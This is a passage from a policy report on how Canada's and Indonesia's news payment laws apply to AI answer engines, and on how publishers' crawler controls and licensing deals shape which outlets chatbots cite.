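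As in Australia, the amount a newsroom receives doesn't depend on how often Google uses its work or whether an AI Overview names the outlet.

**What the exemption leaves in force.** An exemption automatically removes only the duty to bargain and, with it, compulsory arbitration. The CRTC can lift other duties in the exemption order. The CRTC, in its 2025 letter, and Canadian Heritage both describe Google's exemption as one from mandatory bargaining, so the ban on unfair treatment probably still applies to Google Search. If it does, an eligible newspaper could complain that AI Overviews unfairly leave out its reporting, even though it can't make Google negotiate. Google must also pay fees towards the cost of regulating it, and the CRTC can repeal the exemption if Google acts inconsistently with the Act.

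### Paywalled articles and Google's AI

Some publishers may lose control of their articles in exchange for their share of the money. According to The Wire Report's *Online News Act undermines outlets’ ability to prevent AI scraping, copyright violations*, a parliamentary committee heard testimony that the Act effectively forces Canadian publishers to surrender control of paywalled articles to Google's AI systems.

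This could happen through the exemption rules. To join the Collective, a news business must attest that Google Search makes its news available. A publisher that completely blocked Google's crawler to keep its subscriber-only articles out of AI summaries might no longer be able to attest to this truthfully. It would also lose its search traffic, which is probably the greater deterrent for most newspapers.

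Google's best response is the Search Console opt-out. If it works as promised, a publisher can refuse AI features and keep its place in Search and its claim on the fund. The opt-out doesn't help with articles that Google's systems have already used, and the Act gives publishers no separate right to refuse AI uses.

### What happened when Meta removed news

Meta also met the government's description of a platform that should pay, but in August 2023 it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. The company says the Act therefore doesn't apply to it.

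The ban hurt publishers much more than it hurt Meta. *Old News, New Reality* (2024), by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that after a year Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Other social networks didn't make up the loss, and total engagement fell by 43%. About 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Engagement isn't the same as revenue or visits, and some struggling local outlets would have stopped posting anyway, but a fall this large in one year is hard to explain without the ban. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah also found that small and minority-language publishers were among the most affected.

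Only 22% of Canadians in the Observatory's research knew that Meta had banned news, and many still saw it there as screenshots. According to Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a long-standing critic of the Act, TikTok and YouTube became important news sources for young people. Reuters reported in late August 2023 that daily users and time spent on the Facebook app in Canada were roughly unchanged, based on data from the analytics company Similarweb.

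A law that makes platforms pay for showing news works only if they would lose more by dropping news than by paying. Google kept news because its search engine would be visibly worse without it, although it too threatened to drop news until the government capped its payments. Answer engines look more like Google than Meta in this respect. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answer news questions far less accurately without web search, so an engine that dropped all news would be much less useful. But an engine could drop only Canadian outlets and get Canadian stories from American newspapers or from rewrites. Its users might notice as little as Facebook's did, and the newsrooms that did the reporting would lose both the payment and the link.

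One way to close this exit is to charge large platforms whether or not they carry news, as Australia now does. Another is a "must-carry" rule, which would make platforms keep showing all eligible outlets. Some experts told Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah that a stronger section 51 could have worked this way and made Meta's ban more difficult. Such a rule suits a social network better than an answer engine, which can't cite every eligible outlet in a four-sentence answer.

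Whether Meta escaped the Act is still open. A group of local independent television stations has asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain, arguing that Facebook and Instagram still make its members' news available. The CRTC published the application in February 2026, and Meta did not respond. The case was still undecided in November, when MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) complained that the regulator had held it for 290 days. The blog also points out that Meta lets some minor outlets post stories from the Canadian Press, the national news agency, every day. A ruling that such posts count as making news available would show how broadly the CRTC reads the phrase, which would also matter to chatbot companies.

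### AI policy and the trade talks in 2026

Canadian ministers have criticised how AI companies use news but have not proposed a law about it. In March 2026, a reporter asked Marc Miller, the culture minister, whether the government might extend the Act to AI companies. He replied that the issue was making sure companies behave responsibly, not opening up the legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Culture minister says ‘serious conversation’ needed about AI systems and news media*). He also said that having news "cannibalized and regurgitated" undermines its purpose. A day earlier, a report had found that AI systems rely on Canadian journalism without paying for it or crediting it properly.

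Parliament's heritage committee has gone further, recommending that the government uphold the Act in trade negotiations and consider updating it to deal with AI's effect on news media. The recommendation doesn't bind the government, and by November Miller was saying that the Online News Act and its companion law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". That month's federal budget put about C$1.5 billion of new or renewed public money into culture and news, including larger tax credits for journalists' wages. Geist reads this as the end of a decade-long policy of making web companies pay. But the budget didn't repeal the Act, and Google's payments continue.

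The larger threat to the Act came from trade talks with the United States, whose trade representative lists it as an irritant. On 18 August 2026 President Trump announced a provisional deal with Canada. The US trade representative wrote that it would include "digital trade alignment", a phrase that could easily cover the Act. Two days later the Toronto Star, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Act was a likely concession. Prime Minister Mark Carney rejected the deal on 21 August, so any provisional agreement on digital policy never took effect (MediaPolicy.ca, *The public got there first. Carney got there later*, 2026). The head of News Media Canada, the publishers' association, met the minister's office soon afterwards and saw "zero evidence" that the government was moving away from the Act (Legree, *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift away from Online News*, 2026).

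The pressure has continued. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reported that a group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple had raised the Act with American negotiators. In Global News' *Digital issues will stay sticking point in U.S. trade talks*, former Canadian trade negotiator Steve Verheul predicted that Washington wouldn't simply drop the issue. In early November, Meta's Canadian policy director said the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year through the trade talks. Heer (2026) interpreted the statement as a pressure tactic in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*.

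Two weeks later, Politico reported that Meta and the government had been close to an agreement before the talks collapsed. Under Meta's proposal, the company would stop blocking news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption from the Act. Miller called the discussions confidential, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). The government's April briefing note partly supports Politico's report. It records that Meta had shown interest in licensing Canadian news for its AI products if it received an exemption and legal clarity about using news in those products. The request for legal clarity suggests that Meta sees some legal risk in the AI use itself.

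MediaPolicy.ca objects that such a deal would let Meta choose which newsrooms to pay and largely dictate the price. Meta already has AI licences with Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and Le Monde, but none with a Canadian publisher. Under the Act, the CRTC can grant an exemption only if the agreements, taken together, fairly compensate a wide range of outlets across regions and languages. A few licences with large publishers wouldn't meet that test, so the government would probably have to change the rules first.

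On 2 December the union Unifor, which represents many Canadian media workers, wrote to Miller to oppose any exemption for Meta (*Standing up for the Online News Act and rejecting a break*, 2026). The Act was still in force and unamended at that point, and Google's exemption runs until October 2029.

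## What Indonesian law requires: the 2024 regulation and the copyright bill

Indonesia's Presidential Regulation 32 of 2024, usually called the publisher rights regulation, includes a rule on how platforms should design the algorithms that distribute news. Australia and Canada have no such rule. It requires only best efforts and carries no penalty, and few newsrooms have gained much from the regulation so far. Parliament is now debating a copyright bill that would make platforms pay for news, including news used in AI search and AI training.

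### The six duties

President Joko Widodo signed the regulation on 20 February 2024, and it took effect that August. It requires digital platform companies to support quality journalism in six ways (Presiden Republik Indonesia, 2024). Four are worded as outright obligations, and the other two as duties to make best efforts (*upaya terbaik*).

| Duty in Article 5 | Wording | What it could mean for an answer engine |
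|---|---|---|
| (a) Stop spreading or making money from news that breaks the press law, after a report | Mandatory | Offer a reporting channel and drop unlawful articles |
| (b) Help to prioritise and commercialise news from press companies | Best efforts | Prefer press companies' reports to other pages |
| (c) Treat all press companies fairly when offering platform services | Mandatory | Offer large and small outlets comparable terms |
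| (d) Carry out training and programmes for quality, responsible journalism | Mandatory | Run or fund training |
| (e) Design news distribution algorithms that support quality journalism, in line with democratic values, diversity and the law | Best efforts | Take these aims into account in ranking |
| (f) Cooperate with press companies | Mandatory | Sign agreements with publishers |

Some English summaries obscure this difference. The government's own summary, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Gov't Issues Regulation on Publisher Rights* (2024), keeps "best efforts" in both places. The law firm Nusantara Legal Partnership's *General Overview Of Publisher Rights In Indonesia* omits the phrase, so readers would think platforms must build algorithms that support quality journalism. ITIF's *Indonesia's Digital Remuneration Mandate*, a critical note from an American technology think tank, likewise says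 platforms "must prioritize" publishers' content.

The regulation doesn't define "best efforts", which normally means that a company has to try seriously but doesn't have to guarantee the result. To prove a breach, a publisher would have to show that the company hadn't tried seriously. That is hard without the company's design documents and test results, which the regulation gives nobody the power to demand.

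### Fair treatment and the algorithm duty

The fairness duty is not limited to best efforts, but it protects only companies verified by the Press Council (Dewan Pers), which oversees journalistic standards. According to the council's press release *Gugus Tugas dan Tim Seleksi Komite Perpres No. 32 Tahun 2024* (2024), large and small companies should get the same fair treatment as long as they are verified. An AI company that offered licences only to the big Jakarta groups would be open to complaint.

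It is less clear whether the duty covers ranking. The text requires fairness "in offering" platform services. A verified local newspaper that an answer engine never cites could argue that appearing in answers is the service. The company could reply that the duty concerns the terms it offers publishers, and that fair treatment doesn't mean equal space. Under either reading, a written quality standard would help the company defend itself, as it would under Canada's ban on unfair treatment.

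The algorithm duty is narrower than it first appears, because the regulation defines an algorithm as a complex system that platforms use to personalise content. The operator of an engine that gave everyone the same answer could argue that it has no such algorithm. OpenAI would find that harder to argue for ChatGPT, which may use a reader's location and saved memories when it searches.

The word for diversity is *kebhinekaan*, which echoes the national motto, usually translated as "unity in diversity". It suggests the variety of Indonesia's peoples, religions and regions more than the number of news outlets. An answer engine that cited ten Jakarta websites on a dispute in Papua might therefore use many sources without fulfilling the purpose of the duty.

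The 2024 regulation does not define quality journalism. The nearest guide is its definition of news, which covers work by journalists at Indonesian press companies who follow the code of ethics and the press law. A company that wanted to show that it had made its best efforts could write down how it ranks news, test whether verified outlets from different regions appear in its answers, and keep the results.

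### Four ways to cooperate

A platform and a press company must put their cooperation into an agreement, which can take four forms:

- a paid licence
- a share of the revenue from using the news, based on a calculation of its economic value
- aggregate data about the people who read the news
- anything else the two sides agree on

The regulation sets neither a formula for the revenue share nor the number of publishers a platform must deal with. It doesn't require payment either, although ITIF describes Google and Meta as companies that must sign payment agreements. A platform could use one of the permitted forms by giving publishers only reader statistics.

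Reader data from an answer engine could be valuable. A newspaper can count the people who click through to its website, but only the AI company can see how many answers drew on the newspaper's reporting and what readers had asked.

If talks fail, either side can turn to arbitration or another form of dispute resolution outside the ordinary courts. There is no timetable, no final-offer rule and no provision for a platform that refuses to take part.

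### The committee and what publishers have received

The Press Council appoints a committee to make sure platforms meet their duties. The committee started work on 1 September 2024 with 11 members. It can supervise platforms, help the parties through a dispute and make recommendations to the communications minister, and it must publish a report at least once a year. It can't fine anyone or impose a deal, and the regulation sets no penalties that a minister could apply on its advice. Hadi (2024) describes its role in enforcement as "passive".

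The committee's guidelines on applying the regulation and settling disputes followed on 10 March 2025. *Local media outlets court Google, Meta as publishers' rights rule takes shape* (Hadi, 2025) reported that month that publishers had not yet seen any financial benefit. Wahyu Dhyatmika, who chaired the online publishers' association AMSI, said that some publishers had contracts, such as for Google's news licensing programme, News Showcase, but that the platforms had held back until the guidelines appeared. He hoped they would now carry out the contracts.

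Results were still limited a year later. The committee's deputy chair, Indriaswati Dyah, said in *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (Khalisha, 2026) that only 33 of more than 1,000 online outlets had obtained cooperation with Google, and that platforms were complying poorly. That is around 3%, and some of the 33 may have received something other than money. By comparison, the Canadian fund paid 459 news businesses in its first year.

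### The trade agreement with the United States

Even these duties may stop applying to American companies. On 19 February 2026 Indonesia and the United States signed a trade agreement with an annex on digital services. VOI's *KTP2JB Protes Lampiran Perjanjian Dagang RI-AS* (2026), which uses the committee's Indonesian initials, quotes the disputed clause. It commits Indonesia not to require American platforms to support domestic news organisations through paid licences, sharing of user data or profit sharing. Those are the first three forms of cooperation in the regulation, so only "other agreements" would remain, and a platform can decline those.

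The committee's chair, Suprapto, said that platforms already did not fully comply when they had an obligation, and would comply even less if cooperation became voluntary. The trade association CCIA (2026) welcomed the agreement and its clause on news payments.

The clause binds Indonesia only once the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) takes effect, which happens 90 days after the governments notify each other that they have finished their domestic procedures, or on another date they choose. In August, CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) still discussed what the digital terms of such agreements could achieve "if operationalized". If the clause takes effect, the regulation's payment options would bind a Chinese or Indonesian AI company but not OpenAI or Google.

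### Is an AI company a platform company?

The regulation does not mention AI. It defines a digital platform company as a private operator of an electronic system that runs a digital platform service and uses it commercially by collecting and processing data. The service must collect, process, distribute and present news digitally, include interaction with news, and act as an intermediary in presenting news, mainly for business. It must also be present in Indonesia. The regulation sets no minimum revenue or number of users, so it could cover a small AI start-up that the Australian and Canadian thresholds would exclude.

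A chatbot with web search fits most of this definition. Its search provider collects and processes news reports, and the chatbot presents what they contain. If the chatbot links to the reports, it also acts as an intermediary between newsroom and reader. The company's best reply is that the regulation defines news as the journalist's own work, whereas the chatbot presents text it wrote itself. That argument is less convincing if the answer quotes the article or shows a preview of it. The company could also say that its product isn't mainly about news, but neither is Google Search, which ITIF names as one of the regulation's main targets.

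So a chatbot with search probably falls within the definition, and an AI Overview almost certainly does because it is part of Google Search. A chatbot that answers from training alone probably doesn't, because it doesn't distribute news reports. Even so, the Press Council said in June 2026 that AI companies had never paid for journalistic work, according to CNN Indonesia's *Dewan Pers Ungkap Perusahaan AI Tak Pernah Bayar Karya Jurnalistik* (2026).

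### The copyright bill

The bill would amend the Copyright Law of 2014. Under the current law, anyone can quote, aggregate or republish news without paying as long as they name the source, according to Masduki, a professor of media studies at the Islamic University of Indonesia, in *Hak Cipta dan Keberlanjutan Jurnalisme Berkualitas* (2026). Dahlan Dahi of the Press Council complained about the same rule in The Star's *Indonesia's Press Council proposes economic rights for journalistic works* (2026). On that reading, answer engines already have a legal reason to credit newsrooms by name, because they can use the news for free only if they do.

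The bill would replace this arrangement with a right to payment. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri's *Regulatory Update on Indonesia's Copyright Bill*, a law firm's summary of the draft, journalists would count as creators and press companies would hold the economic rights. Platforms that aggregate news, index it or train AI on it would have to pay through collective management organisations, which collect royalties and pass them to rights holders.

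Deck (2026) adds in *Indonesia's new copyright bill would force Google and Meta to pay*, citing Reuters, that platforms would owe payment even for link previews and snippets, including those in AI search products. Platforms that didn't comply could lose their local business permits, a much stronger threat to a company with Indonesian offices or advertisers than anything in the 2024 regulation.

The most important word in the law firm's summary may be "indexing". Search providers index far more articles than they show, and a charge for indexing would apply before any reader asked a question. A company could pay less by indexing fewer outlets, and it would probably drop small local newsrooms first. The savings would depend on rates that don't exist yet, because lawmakers have left the collection of royalties to later technical rules, as Al Fiqri (2026) reported in July in *Aturan Royalti Karya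 Jurnalistik Masuk RUU, Baleg DPR*.

The state would supervise, but not run, the organisations that collect the royalties, at least in the version of the bill that lawmakers agreed in March. *Indonesia's AI copyright push opens new front in war over digital content* (Yuniar, 2026) describes several such organisations. According to the House of Representatives' news service (DPR, 2026), they would collect and distribute the royalties and report on their performance and finances to the minister through a National Collective Management Commission. Some press accounts get this wrong, including Deck's, which describes a single "state-run" organisation.

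The bill isn't law. The House adopted it as its own initiative, and a working committee formed on 6 October must go through 1,117 items submitted by the government. Aljannah reported in *Baleg DPR RI Bentuk Panja Pembahasan RUU Hak Cipta* that lawmakers aimed to finish by December 2026. That date has probably slipped. Pramesi (2026) reported in *Bertemu LMC, Pimpinan Baleg DPR* that, after a meeting on 1 December, the leadership of parliament's legislation body indicated the bill would likely pass the following year. Any of the terms above could change before it passes.

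### The arguments over payment

The Press Council's chairman, Komaruddin Hidayat, has called it "robbery" for AI companies to take journalism without paying royalties. In VOI's *AI Company Must Pay Royalties if it Uses Journalists' Works* (2026), he says that investigative reporting is slow and expensive, while digital platforms are eroding the income that pays for it. Letting others use news for free if they named the source made more sense when the name brought readers to the newspaper, but few people click through from a chatbot.

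Google, Meta and TikTok put their case to a parliamentary hearing on 11 November. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Tech platforms push back on Indonesia's news payment plan*, Google's Agung Pamungkas said that paying to show links would limit Indonesians' access to news. Meta's Berni Moestafa argued that publishers could lose traffic, advertising and subscriptions, and that directing readers to an article is different from republishing it. Meta's removal of news in Canada makes the predicted losses credible, partly because Meta's own decisions would determine whether they happened.

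TikTok's Noudhy Valdryno asked lawmakers to exempt content from AI disclosure rules if a person had used AI only for assistance. He also wanted to keep the safe harbour, which protects platforms from liability for what users upload, because platforms can't reliably tell who owns a work.

Moestafa's distinction makes sense for links, and the bill, as Deck describes it, doesn't make it. But the distinction is a poor defence of an AI summary that gives readers what they wanted from the article, and it doesn't cover training. A bill that charged for summaries and training but left plain links free would address much of the platforms' testimony. It would also avoid giving AI companies a reason to drop links, whereas the Canadian Act may give them one.

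Many small publishers share the worry about links. *LMC Desak RUU Hak Cipta Lindungi Media Lokal, Bukan Batasi Distribusi Berita* (Kubus, 2026) reports that the Local Media Community, a network of hundreds of local and smaller outlets, met the legislation body's deputy chair on 1 December to urge parliament to protect local media without restricting the distribution of news. The group described a potential "link tax" as a threat to them, according to *Temui Baleg DPR, LMC Soroti Ancaman Revisi UU Hak Cipta* (Baiquni, 2026). Readers will look for a well-known national newspaper by name, so it can survive with fewer links, but a district news site may have no way of being found except through links.

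Small outlets also face difficulty over how the money is divided. Masduki notes that the model for the collecting organisations is still disputed, and that some would put a fair split between large and small outlets ahead of purely commercial deals. Fitrianggraeni and Putri report that royalties left unclaimed for two years would go into a fund for social assistance and training. A small newsroom that never joined a collecting organisation could therefore earn royalties but not receive them.

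### Press freedom

Any system in which the state helps decide which journalism deserves support could be turned against critical newsrooms. In the 2024 regulation, this risk comes mostly from the committee's composition. The coordinating minister for politics, law and security chooses up to five experts and the communications ministry fills one seat, so the government chooses six of the 11 members when every seat is filled. If members can't reach consensus, they vote by majority. A majority chosen by ministers could therefore interpret "quality journalism", which the regulation leaves undefined, and advise another minister on whether an algorithm supports it.

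Widodo replied, in the speech announcing the regulation, that it governed the business relationship between publishers and platforms, not what the press published. The regulation's text partly supports him. The committee must act independently, its experts can't have ties to platforms or press companies, and the Press Council, not a ministry, verifies the outlets. The harm the committee could do is also limited because it can only recommend. If parliament gave it power to impose penalties, as publishers might reasonably want, the way ministers choose its members would matter much more.

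The duty to act on reports of unlawful news is a smaller risk. The regulation doesn't say who decides whether an article breaks the press law, so the platform has to judge. An answer engine could avoid trouble by dropping every reported article, but then an official who disliked a story could remove it from AI answers by reporting it. A careful company would check each report and record the reasons for its decision.

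The copyright bill raises more serious concerns because it carries real sanctions. Indra (2026), in *Copyright Law amendment threatens press freedom*, reports that several draft articles could lead to the prosecution of journalists and content creators whose work criticises officials. In November, the digital rights group SAFEnet joined the local outlets in warning that platforms might remove journalism and that the public could lose access to information, according to *Revisi UU Hak Cipta Terancam Batasi Distribusi Berita* (2026). These risks exist whether or not the state runs the royalty collectors. But even if it doesn't, a minister who receives the collectors' financial reports would have some leverage over the press if royalties became a large part of newspapers' income.

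The government has responded by promising clear limits. Agung Damarsasongko, the law ministry's director for copyright, said the revision should make royalty management transparent and accountable (Taufan, 2026, *Revisi UU Hak Cipta, DJKI Tekankan Pentingnya Tata Kelola Royalti*). His directorate wants platforms' duties to be clear and proportionate. In the same article, Muhammad Fatahillah Akbar, a criminal law scholar at Gadjah Mada University, argues that criminal penalties should be a last resort for cases that amount to piracy. Writing that limit into the bill would protect journalists better than an official's assurance. So would requiring the collectors to divide royalties by a published formula, which would leave a minister little room to reward friendly newsrooms.

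## Deciding which news an answer engine may use

The Australian, Canadian and Indonesian news payment laws don't directly settle whether an answer engine may read a particular article. In practice, that depends mostly on the controls publishers put on their websites, the contracts they sign, and how far AI companies respect both. An outlet that the engine can't read won't be among its sources, however good its reporting is.

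### What each control stops

The oldest control, robots.txt, stops only companies that choose to obey it. It also covers a website rather than an article, so it doesn't affect copies on other sites or copies that a company collected before the publisher added the rule.

A publisher can allow some uses and refuse others if the AI company runs a separate crawler for each use, as OpenAI does. A newspaper that refuses only GPTBot, the training crawler, keeps its new articles out of training but stays in ChatGPT's search. If it refuses only OAI-SearchBot, the search crawler, OpenAI can still train on its articles but shouldn't use them in search answers. Refusing ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages when a user's request calls for them, may achieve nothing, because OpenAI doesn't promise to honor the refusal.

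Publishers can also make their servers refuse any request that carries an AI crawler's name. This stops crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but not those that pose as ordinary browsers. Blocking requests this way can shut out useful activity by the same company, such as search indexing, as Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao point out in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

A paywall keeps the full text from anyone without a subscription, although many newspapers let search crawlers through so their articles can rank in search results. A paywall doesn't protect the facts once another outlet has rewritten the story, and chatbots cover paywalled stories nearly as often as free ones.

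A contract is the only control a publisher can enforce without first winning an argument about copyright. It binds only the company that signed it, but it can set the price, the length of extracts, the credit and whether the company may train on the articles. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that the Guardian's agreement with OpenAI, for example, covers short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT, with credit and payment.

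### Refusing Google's summaries without leaving Google Search

Google is a harder case because one crawler, Googlebot, collects pages both for ordinary search results and for the AI summaries above them. The table lists a publisher's options, based on Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
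| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Google reading the site | The site largely disappears from Google Search |
| The "nosnippet" tag | Use in AI Overviews | Ordinary search results lose their text previews too |
| Google-Extended, a name that sites can list in robots.txt | Training of Gemini models, and use in the Gemini chatbot's answers | AI Overviews and AI Mode can still use the articles |
| The Search Console setting, introduced in June 2026 | Use in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles | Google can still train on the articles unless the site also lists Google-Extended |

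In 2025, before a meeting with News Media Canada, the publishers' association, Canada's federal industry department drafted questions about what an "effective, fair opt-out mechanism" from AI Overviews would look like and how the government could stop platforms from retaliating against publishers that used it. Hathout reported this in *ISED inquired about ‘opt-out mechanism’ for AI-generated news summaries on tech platforms*. Paul Deegan, who heads the association, told Hathout that publishers who block Google's AI crawler drop out of search, which is true of Googlebot but not of Google-Extended. He wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI.

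On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed rules on Google, which its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains. Google must let publishers withhold their articles both from training its AI models and from grounding its AI answers. It must not penalise publishers for this by lowering their ranking or changing how their articles look in ordinary results. Publishers must also be able to withhold sections of a site or single pages from grounding, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations but leave its football results in. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply and has three more months to add the page-level control, according to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

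The rules apply to what Google shows users in the UK, but Google has offered the Search Console setting to all websites worldwide since 31 August, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported. A Canadian newspaper can therefore use the setting, though no Canadian regulator has ordered Google to offer it. If Google broke its promise not to penalise sites that use the setting, the newspaper might be able to complain under the Online News Act's ban on unfair treatment.

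Like Deegan, several British publishers wanted separate crawlers, arguing that these would make Google's compliance easier to monitor. They have a point, because a publisher could check its own server logs to see whether the AI crawler was visiting, whereas with a switch it has to trust Google or the regulator. The CMA thought that monitoring would be about as easy either way and that separate crawlers would cost much more. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, so a second crawler of that size would put a small extra load on a very large number of sites.

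The CMA also left a gap. Google can't get round a refusal by paying another company to crawl the site, but it can still use articles that appear in open-source datasets. Many publishers objected because the legality of some material in those datasets is disputed.

### Why few publishers may opt out

A publisher that opts out probably won't get its lost readers back. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* argues that Google will still show a summary written from other outlets' reports, and those outlets will get the links. Each newspaper then does better by staying in, even if all of them would gain by leaving together. The argument is strongest for news that dozens of outlets carry. A newspaper with exclusive reporting has more to gain from refusing, at least until another outlet rewrites its story.

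Opting out may also hurt publishers more than they expect. NewzDash, which sells news-tracking tools, found that 15.5% of Google's Top Stories rows in US trending-news results appeared inside an AI Overview. Its founder thinks publishers that opt out will lose those places too. Google hasn't confirmed this, and Search Engine Journal notes that NewzDash gave no sample sizes. Publishers can't easily estimate the loss themselves, because when the setting launched worldwide, Google's reports showed how often their pages appeared in AI features but not how many clicks they got. The CMA requires Google to report clicks too.

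Money also deters publishers from opting out. Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its paid AI pilot if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). This might not break the CMA's rule against penalties, which concerns search results. Google could reasonably say that it has no reason to pay for articles its AI can't use. But the larger publishers, which are most likely to get a deal, could also best afford to test the opt-out.

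The CMA has said it will watch whether publishers can get fair payment, and will bring forward further measures if they can't.

### The argument over robots.txt

In 2026, Anthropic proposed to Australia a training opt-out based on robots.txt, which works only if crawlers obey the file. Stan reports that SBS rejected the proposal because it says the file is "routinely ignored or bypassed", and that SBS wants AI companies to be responsible for avoiding wrongdoing.

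Anthropic's approach has practical advantages. The robots.txt standard dates from 1994, costs nothing to use and doesn't require a small publisher to negotiate with anyone. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 96.4% of reputable news sites already had a robots.txt file, and they cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that the major AI crawlers generally respect these files.

Some evidence also supports SBS. Another study they cite, by Kim and colleagues, found only moderate compliance among AI bots, although some of the apparent violations came from impostors using a known crawler's name. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to get round blocks. Perplexity told Tobitt that it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they would too.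 On this evidence, "routinely ignored" is too strong for the large companies that have promised to obey, but "bypassed" is fair, because a company can keep its own crawler out of a site and still buy the same pages from a supplier.

SBS's complaint about the burden on owners is harder to answer. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted 63 AI crawlers, and the average reputable site named 15.5 of them in its file. Under Anthropic's proposal, a site that missed a new crawler would in effect have agreed to training.

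The proposal covers only training, so it would leave open whether a company may fetch an article to answer a question.

### Reliable outlets block AI crawlers more often

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also checked whether 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the ratings organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, refused AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable sites fully refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. By May 2025 about 45% of reputable sites refused ChatGPT-User, while no single crawler was refused by as many as 5% of misinformation sites.

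Obeying these blocks lowers the average quality of the remaining sources. Suppose an index covers 900 reliable sites and 100 unreliable ones. If 45% of the reliable sites and 5% of the unreliable ones block the engine, 495 reliable and 95 unreliable sites remain, and the unreliable share rises from 10% to 16%.

The real gap between reputable and misinformation sites is probably smaller than the robots.txt figures suggest. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused to return a page. Under Anthropic-AI, the only other crawler name they tested this way, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The ratings also mostly cover English-language outlets.

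Unreliable sites can make up a larger share of the index without appearing more often in answers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found that low-credibility outlets rarely appeared among the more than 366,000 citations it examined, 9% of which went to news. An engine that cites a few pages can usually still find reliable ones about a national election. The risk is greater for a local story that only two or three newsrooms have covered. If they refuse the engine access, it may be left with a rewrite of their coverage, a partisan site or nothing.

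### How access changes which outlets appear

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, tested this in October and November 2025. Its researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 100 news questions on topics from politics to sport. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and collected more than 2,500 links, counting only those within the text of an answer and repeated links once. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the 100 questions.

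Tobitt reported that the BBC accounted for 41% of the news links in AI Overviews and none in Gemini. Both are Google products, but at the time the BBC could opt out of Gemini, though not AI Overviews, without affecting its place in search. A gap that large is hard to explain by different judgements of the BBC's quality. The BBC was also missing from ChatGPT. It blocks Perplexity's crawler, but was still Perplexity's most-cited news source, with 31% of links.

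Suzgun and colleagues' February 2026 test fits the same pattern, since Grok cited the BBC often while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did. When a major outlet is absent from an engine's answers, an auditor should check whether the engine has access to it before looking for bias in the ranking.

### Do AI companies favour the publishers they pay?

The IPPR test gives only weak evidence that payments affect which outlets an answer engine uses. The Guardian, which OpenAI pays, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, more than any other outlet, according to IPPR's *Revealed*. But it also led on Gemini, appearing in 53% of answers, and its share of news links was higher there, at 37% against 27% on ChatGPT. Google announced its first AI payments to news publishers in December 2025, after the test, as Tobitt (2026) notes in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*.

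A deal did not guarantee a prominent place either. News Corp, which owns the Sun, is also an OpenAI partner, but the Sun appeared in 1% of ChatGPT's answers. The Guardian's success probably has a lot to do with being a large newspaper that anyone can read for free, at a time when the BBC was refusing both chatbots access.

A licence could still have raised the Guardian's share on ChatGPT somewhat. The test can't rule this out because it used 100 questions from one country and had no data from before the deal. IPPR also warns that the sources can "change overnight". A better test would put the same questions to an engine shortly before and after a deal took effect, and to a rival engine with no deal for comparison.

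A licence helps an outlet even if the ranking gives partners no advantage, because it lets the engine read the outlet's articles. IPPR worries that small and local newsrooms will lose out because they are less likely to get deals.

### What different payment models encourage

Under a flat licence, the AI company pays a fixed sum for a period. Each extra use costs it nothing, so it has a reason to prefer licensed articles to ones it pays for per use. For platforms that face Australia's news charge, the offset makes these deals even cheaper. Near renewal the incentive can reverse, because a publisher that supplies much of the material for the company's answers can demand a higher fee. The company might then want to spread its citations across several outlets. Flat deals also tend to go to large publishers, since negotiating with a small one takes nearly as much work.

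With a revenue share, publishers receive part of the income from answers that use their work. Perplexity launched such a programme in 2024. Suppose a company earns two cents from an answer and owes a quarter of that if it cites a partner. It keeps 1.5 cents if it cites the partner and two cents if it cites someone else, so it has a reason to avoid the publishers it has agreed to pay. It could remove this incentive by setting aside a fixed share of all its revenue and dividing it among publishers according to use. Its total bill would then be the same whichever outlets it cited. Publishers would still have a reason to write whatever the engine is most likely to cite.

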